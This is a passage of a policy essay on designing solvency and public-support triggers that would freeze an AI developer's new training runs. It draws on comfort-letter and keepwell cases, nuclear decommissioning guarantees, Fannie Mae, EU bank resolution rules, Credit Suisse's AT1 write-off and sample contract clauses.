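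The leading English case is *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989). The mining company's English subsidiary asked a bank for a loan, and the bank wanted the parent to guarantee it or borrow jointly. The parent refused to do either and instead wrote that "it is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market collapsed in 1985, the subsidiary could not repay, and the parent refused to pay. The trial judge ruled for the bank, but the Court of Appeal held that the sentence only described the parent's policy at the time of the letter. The parent had accepted "a moral responsibility only" and was free to change that policy.

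Later in 1989 an Australian judge reached the opposite result on very similar words ("it is our practice to ensure"), finding it absurd that businesspeople would bargain so hard over a sentence that bound nobody. Australian courts still don't enforce every such letter, however. In 2025 the New South Wales Court of Appeal refused to make a parent pay the debts of Forex Capital Trading, a subsidiary in liquidation, according to Mondaq's *Are letters of comfort legally binding?*

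A parent may also send a letter of support to the subsidiary itself, often so that an auditor will approve the subsidiary's accounts. CMS's *Are parent company letters of support legally binding?* describes an English case about such letters. The judge thought it improbable that the parent had casually agreed to restore the subsidiary to solvency, which in one year would have meant paying off £271.5 million of liabilities. The subsidiary had also given nothing in return for the letters, so there was no contract even if it had relied on them to keep trading.

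German lawyers distinguish "soft" letters, which express goodwill, from "hard" ones, which commit the parent. A trustee should not have to tell them apart in an emergency, so the agreement can count only a signed deed that names a sum, a payment date and the people who may enforce it. Under English law, a deed also binds the parent even if the subsidiary gives nothing in return, which avoids the problem in the auditors' letters.

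Someone still has to enforce the promise in time. In Chemco Leasing v Rediffusion, a parent had promised to take over its subsidiary's remaining lease debts if it sold the subsidiary to owners the creditor found unacceptable. The parent sold it in November 1981, with three days' notice. The creditor first objected in August 1982, a month after the subsidiary went into liquidation, and lost because it had waited too long.

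### Keepwell deeds

A keepwell deed is a formal promise to keep a subsidiary solvent or supplied with cash. From 2014, mainland Chinese companies had to register guarantees of their offshore subsidiaries' debts, and many used keepwell deeds to avoid that uncertain process, according to Jones Day's *Hong Kong's Highest Court Issues Ruling on Keepwell Deeds* (2025). Two groups later defaulted, and the Hong Kong cases that followed ended very differently.

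Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese technology group, had promised that one of its subsidiaries would have enough cash to repay $450 million of bonds due in December 2020. Three days before the due date, a second subsidiary, which had guaranteed the bonds, agreed to lend $523 million to Tsinghua. The bonds went into default. In June 2023 Hong Kong's High Court ordered Tsinghua to pay the bondholders' trustee $483.8 million, according to *Second Landmark Hong Kong High Court Decision on Enforceability of Keepwell Deeds* (2023) by Kirkland & Ellis, which acted for bondholders. Tsinghua argued that it had needed regulatory approval to send the money, but it had not tried to get it. The judge also took the loan agreement as evidence that Tsinghua had access to dollars. There appears to have been no appeal.

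Peking University Founder Group had made similar promises about $1.7 billion of bonds. This time the subsidiaries' liquidators sued. According to Jones Day, the bondholders left the claim to the liquidators because they expected a friendly claim to do better in the parent's reorganisation than a hostile one. The Court of Appeal held Founder liable for the whole sum, but in March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal reduced the damages to a token amount.

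The court agreed that Founder had broken its promise, but Founder could have kept it by lending the subsidiaries the money. The subsidiaries would then have owed $1.7 billion to Founder instead of to the bondholders, so they had lost nothing by not getting the loan. The loss fell on the bondholders, whose trustee filed its own claim in April 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *All's Well That Ends Well for Keepwell Providers?* (2025).

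One award to a subsidiary survived, for breach of Founder's separate promise that the subsidiary's assets would exceed its liabilities by at least $1. HSF Kramer puts the liability at RMB1.154 billion, or about $160 million. A loan adds as much to a company's debts as to its cash, so it cannot fix a shortfall on the balance sheet.

A parent could thus promise to keep an AI developer funded, break that promise and owe the developer almost nothing. To prevent this, the trustee should be a party to the deed, with its own right to sue. The deed should also require the backer to pay a stated sum into the wind-down reserve, and should make that sum a debt so that nobody has to prove a loss to recover it. It should forbid the backer from providing the sum as a loan.

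### Money that nobody has promised

Australia's solvency test was once whether a company could pay its debts "from its own money". The current test omits those words, and *Solvency/Insolvency* (McQuade, 2015) reports that the main view since Lewis v Doran (2004, upheld on appeal in 2005) has been that outside money can count. The trial judge in that case thought it would be strange to find that a company could not pay debts it had in fact paid with somebody else's money. He was considering debts already paid, but a court considering future debts has to judge whether the outside money will keep coming, and so does the certifier of a trigger.

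Courts often look for a "degree of assuredness" about future support. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Ross (Liquidator) in the matter of Print Mail Logistics (International) Pty Ltd* (2021), a parent had guaranteed its subsidiary's $420,000 loan. The judges considered the guarantee strong evidence, but they also checked whether the parent could pay by looking at its overdraft, cash flow and what it could borrow against its equipment.

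The Federal Court of Australia was more generous in *Project Sea Dragon Pty Ltd v Canstruct Pty Ltd* (2024). Project Sea Dragon was building a prawn farm and had no income, few assets and no loan agreement. Its parent, Seafarms, sent money shortly before each bill fell due. The trial judge held that the company had been insolvent since mid-2020 because Seafarms could stop paying at any time. On appeal, the court found that the company had been solvent until 13 February 2023, the day Seafarms stopped. The two companies had almost the same directors and wanted the same project to succeed, Seafarms had the money, and Project Sea Dragon had paid its bills.

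The appeal court cautioned that although Seafarms would predictably pay debts its subsidiary had chosen to take on, it might refuse to pay an unexpected liability imposed by an outsider. For an AI developer, such a liability could be a large damages award after an accident. A backer's record of paying debts is therefore least reliable as a guide after an accident, which is the situation a safety trigger most needs to cover.

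German law gives a backer's expected support more weight in the test for over-indebtedness than in the test of whether a company can pay its debts now. A company whose debts exceed its assets is not over-indebted if it will probably be able to continue for the next 12 months. In 2021 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf (case 12 W 7/21) held that a start-up can meet this condition with money it expects from an investor, even if it could not sue for that money. Otherwise nearly every young company that spends ahead of its revenue would have to file for insolvency. On the ability to pay debts now, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a parent's binding letter to a creditor was not enough by itself. The subsidiary needed its own claim on the parent, or the actual money.

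These courts were all deciding whether a company was legally insolvent, which can expose its directors to personal liability or force it to close. A training freeze is reversible, so a trigger can require firmer support than the law does.

### What the auditor checks

A drafter might hope to rely on the developer's auditor to assess the backer's support. ISA 570 (Revised 2024), the international auditing standard on whether a company can stay in business, applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Management must assess the company's prospects for at least 12 months from the date it approves the accounts. If management is relying on money from a parent or another outside funder, the auditor must gather evidence that the funder intends to provide it and is able to. Auditors of American companies generally follow separate US standards.

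A parent company may be willing and able to support a developer without being legally obliged to. An auditor may reasonably accept a rich parent's letter of support even though no court would enforce it. Clayton Utz's *Parent company letters of support* mentions letters written "for audit purposes only", a restriction that seems to undermine the audit. The trustee can use the auditor's evidence about the backer's finances, but should have a lawyer confirm separately that the promise is binding.

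### Counting support, excluding it or watching for its withdrawal

A test that includes all expected support may not be triggered until the backer leaves. Project Sea Dragon would have passed such a test for more than two years and then failed it within a day.

A test that excludes support has the opposite problem. Parents often hold a group's cash centrally, so a healthy subsidiary may have only a few weeks' worth of its own. The developer with $150 million in the bank would fall below the two-month threshold for a wind-down in the earlier table, even before setting aside a reserve. Its parent could fix this by moving a year's spending into the developer's account, but the parent might borrow the money back the next day. An agreement that excludes support therefore also has to restrict loans and dividends to the parent.

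The runway and payment-default tests would work better if they counted only committed support. Excluding the reserve, the same developer would then have seven and a half months of funding, which would put it in the stage where new training runs stop. It would need 15 months of funding to resume them, so the parent would have to raise its facility from $600 million to $1.35 billion. The parent would spend little cash at first, but it would no longer be free to withdraw its support.

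Investors could fairly object that they pay in stages because they do not know whether a young company will succeed, and that the threat of stopping keeps its managers careful with money. If they had to promise 15 months of spending in advance, they might fund fewer developers or give each one less. Careful developers need capital too, even if some people would welcome fewer reckless AI projects. A backer that refuses to commit so much could at least commit the cost of an orderly closure. It could then stop funding the business, but would still have to pay for the wind-down.

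The agreement needs a separate trigger that takes effect when the backer's support fails, whatever the state of the developer's accounts. The backer might withdraw, either by giving notice or by refusing a valid request for money. A facility might lapse because nobody renewed it, or the backer might become too weak to honour its promise. Withdrawal and lapse have definite dates, so they need no forecast, but someone has to examine the backer's finances to detect that it has become too weak.

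### Testing the backer

American nuclear regulators already do this. Dismantling a nuclear site is expensive, and the owner may have little money left when the time comes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets some licence holders cover the cost with a parent's guarantee, provided that the parent passes a financial test. If the parent relies on its accounts, it must satisfy at least two of these conditions:

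- Its liabilities are less than twice its net worth.
- Its yearly net income, plus depreciation and similar charges, is more than 10% of its liabilities.
- Its current assets are more than 1.5 times its current liabilities.

The parent's working capital and tangible net worth (which excludes assets such as goodwill and patents) must also each be at least six times the cost it guarantees. A parent can instead qualify with an investment-grade rating on its latest bonds and a net worth of at least six times the cost. Both routes require tangible net worth of at least $21 million and enough assets in the United States.

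The invented developer needed a wind-down reserve of $435 million, so a parent using the first route would need $2.61 billion of tangible net worth and the same amount of working capital. Most large technology companies could easily meet the net worth requirement, but a company that spends its cash on data centres might not have enough working capital.

The deadlines are as useful as the ratios. The parent must repeat the test within 90 days of the end of each financial year. If it fails, the licence holder must arrange other cover within 120 days of the year-end. To cancel its guarantee, the parent must give 120 days' notice, and if the licence holder has not found a replacement after 90 days, the parent must provide one before it leaves.

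An annual test of the parent's finances is too slow for AI. A parent that got into financial trouble in January might not have to report it until March of the following year. A quarterly test with a 45-day deadline would shorten the delay, and a credit downgrade or missed payment should count as a trigger as soon as it happens.

The nuclear test also assumes that the parent's wealth does not depend much on the site it guarantees. An AI backer's wealth can depend more on the developer. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, would lose much of its value if Anthropic failed. A test of the backer should therefore exclude its stake in the developer and any money the developer owes it. It should also steeply discount the backer's holdings in other AI companies, because an AI crash could ruin the backer and the developer together.

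### Argo AI

Ford and Volkswagen together owned most of Argo AI, a self-driving car company in Pittsburgh. Ford announced a $1 billion investment in 2017, and Volkswagen announced a $2.6 billion investment in 2019 that included its own self-driving unit. On 26 October 2022 they announced that they would stop funding Argo, and the company, which had more than 2,000 employees, began to close.

Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors and profitable, fully autonomous cars were a long way off. It had decided to spend the money on simpler driver-assistance systems instead. Neither backer was close to insolvency, and public reports did not describe missed payments by Argo. A payment-default test limited to overdue bills would probably never have taken effect, and a test that counted expected funding would have taken effect only when the backers left.

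When a withdrawal trigger would have applied would have depended on how the agreement defined withdrawal. Ford said that it made its decision during the quarter that ended on 30 September, almost four weeks before the announcement, and it recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its investment in that quarter. The agreement should therefore require a backer to tell the trustee when its board or senior managers decide to withdraw, without waiting for a public statement. A listed backer may need the trustee to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

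By most accounts the closure was orderly. Ford and Volkswagen offered jobs to many of the staff, and Ford later built a driver-assistance subsidiary around about 550 of them. But both companies could afford this and wanted the engineers. A backer that was short of money or no longer wanted anything the developer had would have less reason to be generous.

### The power to choose when the developer fails

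A backer that pays a developer's bills can also decide when the developer becomes insolvent. The Project Sea Dragon case is a clear example. On 3 February 2023, an adjudicator decided that the company owed a builder, Canstruct, about A$14 million, due on 10 February. Its parent, Seafarms, had enough money to pay, with about A$20 million in cash at the end of December. But Seafarms withdrew its support on 13 February, and the subsidiary entered administration the next day.

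Under the plan the directors had already made, Seafarms would put in A$3.5 million, the small creditors would be paid in full, and Canstruct would get about 10 cents in the dollar. Seafarms would then resume funding the project. The deal needed a majority of creditors by both number and value. The offer of full payment to the small creditors secured the majority by number. Seafarms and its related companies provided the majority by value, as they held nearly all the debt behind the votes in favour. The courts cancelled the arrangement as an abuse of the insolvency rules and ordered the company wound up, but the appeal did not end until November 2024.

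An AI developer's parent could try the same thing after an accident. If a court awarded the victims $2 billion, the parent could stop funding the subsidiary, let it fail and buy its models from the administrator without the debt. The agreement can make this less attractive by requiring the parent to pay the closure costs anyway and barring it from buying the models unless it also takes on the victims' claims. The restriction on buying the models might not be enforceable in insolvency proceedings unless the parent has agreed to it separately.

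A backer's threat to withhold money may matter more than actually withholding it. A backer can tell managers that the next payment depends on releasing a model by June, and no insolvency trigger will detect the threat as long as the payment arrives. The agreement could forbid backers from tying money to a release date and require the developer to report any such demand to the trustee. Backers would resist a ban on ordinary commercial targets, so a narrower rule might let them set a release date but require them to extend it when safety tests overrun.

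A backer might also withhold money to trigger the freeze. Google is a large investor in Anthropic but makes competing models, so it could in theory gain from a pause at Anthropic, although the pause would also damage its investment. The developer should have a short period to replace one backer's money with another's. As with an overdue bill, it should not start new training runs during that period.

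### A sample clause

The numbers are illustrative, as before.

1. **What counts.** The runway and payment-default tests count a backer's money only if the developer could legally demand it today and use it for any purpose. A guarantee counts only against the debt it covers. The balance-sheet test counts no unpaid support.
2. **Closure commitment.** Each backer that owns more than 25% of the developer signs a deed promising its share of any shortfall in the wind-down reserve. It owes this sum to the trustee as a debt, and may not provide it as a loan to the developer.
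3. **Withdrawal.** This occurs when a backer decides to stop or substantially reduce its funding, or fails to meet a valid request for money within five business days. The backer must tell the trustee of such a decision within two business days.
4. **Lapse.** A facility lapses for this purpose six months before it expires, unless the backer has renewed or replaced it.
5. **Weakness.** Every quarter, the backer must show that its tangible net worth is at least six times its closure commitment, leaving out its interest in the developer. It must also have an investment-grade rating or meet two of the three nuclear ratios. A missed deadline counts as a failure.
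6. **Consequence.** After any event in paragraphs 3 to 5, the developer may not start a new training run above a stated size. If it has not replaced the support within 30 days, the freeze covers runs in progress too.
7. **Exit.** A backer may end its closure commitment on 120 days' notice, but only after it has paid its share into the reserve or another qualifying backer has taken it over.
8. **Money going the other way.** The developer may not lend to a backer, guarantee its debts or pay it a dividend if this would leave the developer with less than 12 months of spending, counted under paragraph 1.

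### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX owns xAI outright and has an investment-grade credit rating, so it would probably pass the rating part of paragraph 5. But its wealth would not count in xAI's runway test unless it had made a binding promise to give xAI the money. SpaceX could sign a facility at any time, so its willingness to do so is a useful test of how firmly it intends to support xAI.

Income from outside the group complicates the calculation. From 2027, Anthropic can end its computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so a cautious certifier would count only about three months of payments, or $9.3 billion at the full price. The certifier would first check which company in the group was entitled to the payments, because money that belonged to SpaceX would be parental support.

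A parent can also avoid a trigger by absorbing the developer. If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, there would be no separate company to test for solvency, and a group with a profitable rocket or satellite business might pass every test while underfunding its AI safety team. The agreement should bind whichever company takes over the models and require separate accounts for the AI business. It should also treat a decision to close or sharply cut that business as a withdrawal of support, even if the parent has plenty of money.

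## When the backer is a state

A test of a parent company's finances can show that its promise of support has become worthless. That test is of little use when the backer is the United States government, which borrows and spends in a currency it issues. It could cover the $45 billion of cash that OpenAI expected to use in 2026 with no risk of running out of dollars. Some states have less freedom. France shares its currency with other countries, and the United Arab Emirates has to earn the dollars it spends on American chips. But most rich states reach political limits on their support for a developer long before they reach financial ones.

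Unlike a parent company, a state can also change the law, decline to enforce it, or help a company without saying so. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) borrows the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which use cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which use looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors. It classes the permitting bill that the US Senate passed in November 2026 as covert, because the bill would help the AI industry without promising it any money. It also cites a White House request on 12 November that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

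Both writers are hostile to the industry, and the word "bailout" means very little if it covers every favourable law. But the liability example matters for a balance-sheet test. If the government abolishes $3 billion of damages claims against a developer, the developer's position improves by $3 billion although nobody has paid it anything.

### The soft budget constraint

In the late 1970s the economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned factories in socialist Hungary hardly ever closed, however much money they lost. The state gave them subsidies, reduced their taxes, lent them money it did not expect them to repay, or let them raise their prices. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. A company with a hard constraint has to stop when its money runs out, but these factories could overspend and then bargain for more. Their managers knew this, so they had little reason to control costs.

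Maskin and Xu (2000) surveyed theories of why states behave this way. In one well-known explanation, each rescue makes sense when it happens. Suppose a state has spent $10 billion on a hypothetical developer's new model. Finishing it will take another $10 billion, and the result will be worth $13 billion. If the state stops now, it can sell what exists for $1 billion. Finishing would net $3 billion from this point, which is more than the sale would bring in, so the state pays and ends up spending $20 billion on something worth $13 billion. The managers would not have proposed the project if they had believed that the state would refuse the second payment.

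A developer in this position never really faces a solvency test, because it pays every bill on time and its assets recover each time the state sends money. A subsidy alone does not have this effect. If a state pays a developer $2 billion a year and always refuses to pay more, the developer has a hard budget constraint. The constraint becomes soft when the state adds money after the developer overspends, so a drafter should look for that extra money.

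### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. Private shareholders owned both companies, but investors had long assumed that the government would rescue them. In July 2008, with the housing market collapsing, Congress wrote a test into law that contains both standard definitions of insolvency. Under 12 U.S.C. 4617(a)(4), in the U.S. Code, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) "shall" put either company into receivership on finding, in writing, that one of two things has been true for 60 days:

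- The company's assets are less than its obligations.
- The company is not generally paying its debts as they fall due, leaving out debts in genuine dispute.

Receivership would have meant winding the company up. In September 2008 the FHFA instead put both companies into conservatorship, under which it ran them and tried to restore them to health. The stakes were large, since the Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that the two owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. The Treasury signed a funding agreement with each company at the same time, and the agreements worked like this:

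1. At the end of each quarter, the company compared its assets with its liabilities.
2. If the liabilities were larger, the FHFA asked the Treasury for the difference.
3. The Treasury had 60 days to pay.
4. In return, the amount that the company's preferred shares entitled the Treasury to claim went up by the same sum.

The payment in the last step brought the company's net worth back up to zero because preferred shares, unlike a loan, did not add to its debts.

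Fannie Mae ended 2008 with liabilities $15.2 billion greater than its assets. The Treasury covered the gap by the end of March. By then the company had a new gap of $19 billion, which it reported in May, and the Treasury covered that too. Net worth fell below zero repeatedly, but never for the full 60 days as the FHFA counted them. The FHFA started counting no earlier than the deadline for publishing the quarter's accounts, which gave the Treasury time to pay. The Treasury's money also paid the creditors, so the companies did not fail the second test either.

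The Treasury also raised its stated limits. It promised each company up to $100 billion in 2008, doubled that in 2009, and at the end of that year agreed to cover whatever the companies lost through 2012. They drew about $191 billion in all.

This was probably better policy than the alternative, since the mortgage market kept working and the Treasury has since received more in dividends than it paid in. But the law failed as a trigger. Congress had made receivership mandatory, yet it did not happen in the crisis Congress wrote the law for, because one part of the government kept paying while another part measured solvency.

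The sample balance-sheet clause would have done a little better, because it tests the developer on the last day of the quarter and a later payment does not undo a failure. Fannie Mae would have failed the test two quarters in a row by March 2009. But the Treasury could have avoided this by paying a day before the quarter ended. Paying early would not avoid a trigger set off by the payment itself.

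### The European rule for banks

European law already takes that approach. Under Article 32(4) of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, a bank is failing or likely to fail if it meets any one of four criteria. The first three are that it has broken the conditions of its licence seriously enough to lose it, that its assets are less than its liabilities, or that it cannot pay its debts, and each also counts if it will happen in the near future. The fourth is that the bank needs "extraordinary public financial support", which means state aid meant to preserve or restore its viability, liquidity or solvency.

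A bank can look solvent in its accounts and still count as failing because it needs the state's help to stay solvent. If no private rescue is likely and intervention is in the public interest, the authorities then take over the bank's rescue or break-up, a process called resolution.

Under the exceptions, a state may support a solvent bank as a precaution against serious disturbance in the economy, provided that the help is temporary and does not cover losses the bank has already made or is likely to make soon. Clifford Chance's *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance* (2026) reports that a 2026 reform changed these exceptions and limited states' ability to add capital as a precaution. According to Ashurst, a state buying a bank's ordinary shares in this way may spend no more than 2% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank must also submit a plan to fix its problems,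 and the authorities can declare it failing if it does not. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so the date the change takes effect can vary by country.

The 2% cap is a serious limit. In 2017 Italy put about €5.4 billion into Monte dei Paschi di Siena as a precaution. The bank had roughly €65 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the cap would have allowed about €1.3 billion.

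States have also avoided limits on public support by using ordinary insolvency proceedings. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) points out that governments have had more freedom to use public money when a bank goes into ordinary insolvency than when it goes into resolution, although resolution is meant for the failures that threaten everybody else. In the same summer as the Monte dei Paschi rescue, two banks in the Veneto region went into Italian insolvency proceedings, and the state paid another bank about €4.8 billion to take over their business. A drafter should therefore define support by what the state provides, regardless of the legal procedure the developer is in.

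### Credit Suisse

The most instructive case is Credit Suisse's contract for its AT1 bonds, a risky kind of debt that a bank can cancel in a crisis. The bonds could become worthless if a "viability event" occurred. One version of that event required a binding commitment of extraordinary public support that improved the bank's capital and without which the bank would have failed.

By 15 March 2023 customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, and the Swiss National Bank announced that day that it would lend to the bank if necessary. Four days later the government announced that UBS, a larger rival, would take over Credit Suisse. The same day the government amended an emergency ordinance to let the regulator, FINMA, order a write-off, and FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all its AT1 bonds, about 16.5 billion Swiss francs' worth. The rescue included a public liquidity backstop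 of up to 100 billion francs and 9 billion francs of protection for UBS against losses, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour in the first case on 1 October 2025 (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court held that the viability event had not happened, because Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements on the day of the write-off and the public measures served only to provide liquidity. It also found that the order had no adequate basis in legislation and that the amendment to the ordinance was unconstitutional.

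The write-off may yet prove lawful. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, and UBS appealed too. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court then suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The appeal was still undecided in October 2026.

FINMA described the state's support as extraordinary, and bankers, ministers and newspapers called it a rescue. The bondholders still won because the clause required a particular kind of support with a particular effect. A trustee who tried to freeze an AI developer under similar wording would face the same kind of defence, that the government's loan was for a data centre and had nothing to do with solvency.

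Another Swiss rule with a simpler trigger has held up better. Article 10a of the Banking Act requires the government to restrict bonuses at a large bank that receives state aid. After the rescue, the finance ministry cancelled unpaid bonuses for Credit Suisse's top executives and cut those at the next two levels by 50% and 25%. The Supreme Court upheld the cuts in September 2026. According to Moneycab's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (in German), the staff argued that the law allowed the government only to delay the payments. The court disagreed and found that the government had been obliged to act. The rule applied because the bank had received aid, and nobody had to show how the aid affected its capital.

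The comparison is imperfect because the bonus rule is a statute and cost each person affected an average of 68,000 francs, while the bondholders lost everything. Judges read a clause more strictly when more is at stake, which is another reason to give a public-support trigger a mild consequence.

### Making the support the event

A public-support trigger takes effect when a state has supported the developer, whatever the developer's accounts show. The definition of support has to cover every way a state can transfer value to the developer, including the reduced taxes and generous prices that Kornai describes. It also needs a way to measure the benefit, since a state can lend on ordinary commercial terms that give the developer no advantage.

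| Form of support | Benefit to count |
|---|---|
| Grant | The whole sum |
| Loan | The interest saved over the life of the loan, compared with what a private lender would charge |
| Guarantee | The interest it saves over the life of the debt, less any fee the state charges |
| Purchase of shares | Whatever the state pays above the price private investors would pay |
| Purchase of services | Whatever the state pays above the market price |
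| Cancelled taxes or debts | The whole sum, if the state does this for the developer alone |

If no private lender or investor would have provided the money on any terms, the whole sum counts as a benefit to the developer. Suppose a state guarantees a ten-year loan of $20 billion, which cuts the developer's interest rate from 9% to 5%. The benefit is the interest saved, which is $800 million a year, or $8 billion over ten years. If banks would have refused to lend without the guarantee, the benefit is the full $20 billion.

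The trigger should also be able to take effect before the state pays. The Treasury signed its agreement with Fannie Mae more than six months before it first had to pay the company. Under Article 32(4), a bank counts as failing when it needs support, even if it has not yet received any. For an AI developer, the trigger can take effect when the developer asks for support in writing, when the state commits to providing it, or when the money arrives, whichever comes first.

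If requests for state help count as a trigger, managers who know that a written request could lead to a freeze will ask in unrecorded conversations instead. The state's commitment to help is harder to hide, at least in a country where the legislature has to approve spending.

### Ordinary public investment

Governments invest in plenty of companies that are not in trouble. By October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them, in companies including quantum computing firms and mining companies, at a total cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A trigger that froze a company whenever the state bought its shares would penalize healthy companies and make AI developers refuse public money that might be useful.

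The price test only partly resolves the largest deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $25, so Intel received no benefit from the price. But the money came from grants that Congress had already created to support chipmaking, and a certifier would have to decide whether those grants counted when the government awarded them.

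Public support should lead to a freeze only if the developer would be short of money without it. This second condition removes most of the remaining problem. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion a month and each borrow $6 billion from a state for five years. The first has $20 billion of its own and could have borrowed the $6 billion from a bank for an extra $100 million a year in interest. Its benefit from the state loan is $500 million over the five years, less than it spends in a month. The second has $4 billion of its own, and no bank would lend to it. Its benefit is the full $6 billion, and without the loan its money would last only four months. The trustee should freeze new training runs at the second developer but not the first.

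This brings back the forecast that a public-support trigger was supposed to avoid, but the forecast now matters much less because the developer has to report the support in any case. The forecast affects only what happens next.

A deeper objection is that state money removes the danger that a safety trigger exists to prevent. A developer that can always ask the treasury for more has no reason to rush a release to pay its staff, and the study of American mines found fewer injuries when a parent had more cash. This is a good argument for keeping the developer open and its safety staff at work, but a weaker one for allowing new training runs. A developer usually asks for rescue after months of shortage, when it may already have cut corners. The money can also stop after an election, or come with a demand to beat another country to the next model. A freeze on new training runs gives the trustee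 time to check for damage before the developer spends the new money on a larger run.

The trigger should also exempt public money for security, safety testing or the wind-down reserve, so that a state can pay for an orderly closure without setting off the trigger.

### A sample clause

The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Public support.** This means any benefit in the table above from a state, or from a fund or company that a state controls.
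2. **Event.** A public-support event occurs when the benefits of the past 12 months exceed one month of the developer's average spending. Each benefit counts from the earliest of the developer's written request, the state's commitment and the payment.
3. **Exceptions.** Support does not count if every company in the industry can have it on the same terms. Nor do shares that a state buys at the same time and price as unconnected private investors, if those investors provide at least half the money. Money that the developer can spend only on security, safety testing or the wind-down reserve does not count either.
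4. **Planned budgets.** If a state owns the developer, money in a published budget covering at least three years does not count. Anything added to that budget later counts in full.
5. **Consequence.** The developer tells the trustee within two business days. If it would have less than 12 months of funding without the support that counts, it may not start new training runs above a stated size until it has 15 months without that support.
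6. **Changes in the law.** For the balance-sheet test, the valuer ignores any later law that reduces what the developer owes for events that have already happened.
7. **Certifier.** Nobody who works for the supporting state may certify the event or excuse it.

The last paragraph comes from the Fannie Mae case, in which the law had an official of the government that was paying make the finding. The fourth paragraph follows from Kornai's work because it distinguishes budgeted funding from a rescue.

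### OpenAI and the backstop

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that a government "backstop" could help attract the investment that AI computing needed. She said loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). OpenAI's computing plans would cost more than $1 trillion. Friar withdrew the remark within days and wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

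None of this would have been an event under the sample clause, because Friar made no written request and the government committed nothing. OpenAI had asked in writing for help that year, but in general terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites a letter from March 2025 supporting tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and another from October asking the government to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the rest of the AI supply chain. Help on those terms would have been open to OpenAI's competitors, so it would have fallen under the exception in paragraph 3. The exception would not cover a guarantee for OpenAI alone. If such a guarantee covered $100 billion of debt for ten years and cut the interest rate by three percentage points, it would be worth $30 billion.

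In a November 2025 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Senator Warren wrote that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that OpenAI mainly wants a bailout, but thinks it gains from seeming likely to get one, because lenders worry less and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support for the industry. On this view, Friar's mistake was to raise the possibility publicly, because the White House then had to deny it.

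Leicht also gives three reasons why a bailout might never come. First, governments rescue companies that employ many voters or that the armed forces need, as the United States did with its carmakers in 2008–09 and with the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make AI look less strategically important. Second, other companies could reuse the data centres and hire the engineers. Third, AI is unpopular, so a rescue would be unpopular too.

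The point about reuse is the most convincing, unless OpenAI's failure sets off other failures that leave few bidders for its data centres. Sacks therefore thought the government could let one developer fail and still keep an AI industry, but Leicht finds it hard to see how. There is more to lose a year later, because OpenAI's valuation has risen from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion and Anthropic is listed on the stock market, so Anthropic's failure would directly hurt ordinary savers.

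Opposition to a rescue has also grown. On 29 October 2026, Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution, Casar (2026), against emergency loans, guarantees or new capital for insolvent AI companies. It calls for these companies to wind down or reorganise through ordinary bankruptcy. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. Another writer on the site welcomed the House resolution as a defence of the free market.

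But the House resolution would not be binding, and even a statute could be repealed in a crisis. In Kornai's terms, a government does not harden a company's budget constraint by saying today that it will not pay, because the reasons for paying will look different when the company is about to fail. Lenders who remember 2008 may still expect a rescue. A trigger that takes effect when a rescue comes does not require anyone to predict whether one will.

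### Developers with state money in 2026

A state can also own part of a developer without supporting it. OpenAI has offered the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. This would be a gift to the state, so it would not count as public support. It might still make a rescue more likely, since a government would want to avoid losing money on its shares. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. After such a gift, the developer should have to prove that any later help from the state was on commercial terms.

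Emirati investors joined OpenAI's autumn funding round alongside private firms such as Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The state's share does not count if all investors pay the same price and unconnected private investors provide at least half the money. This exception would no longer apply if the private investors dropped out and the Emirates provided $15 billion of a $20 billion round. The certifier would then have to ask whether anyone else would have paid that price. The possible lease of computing capacity in the region needs the same check, because a low rent is also a subsidy.

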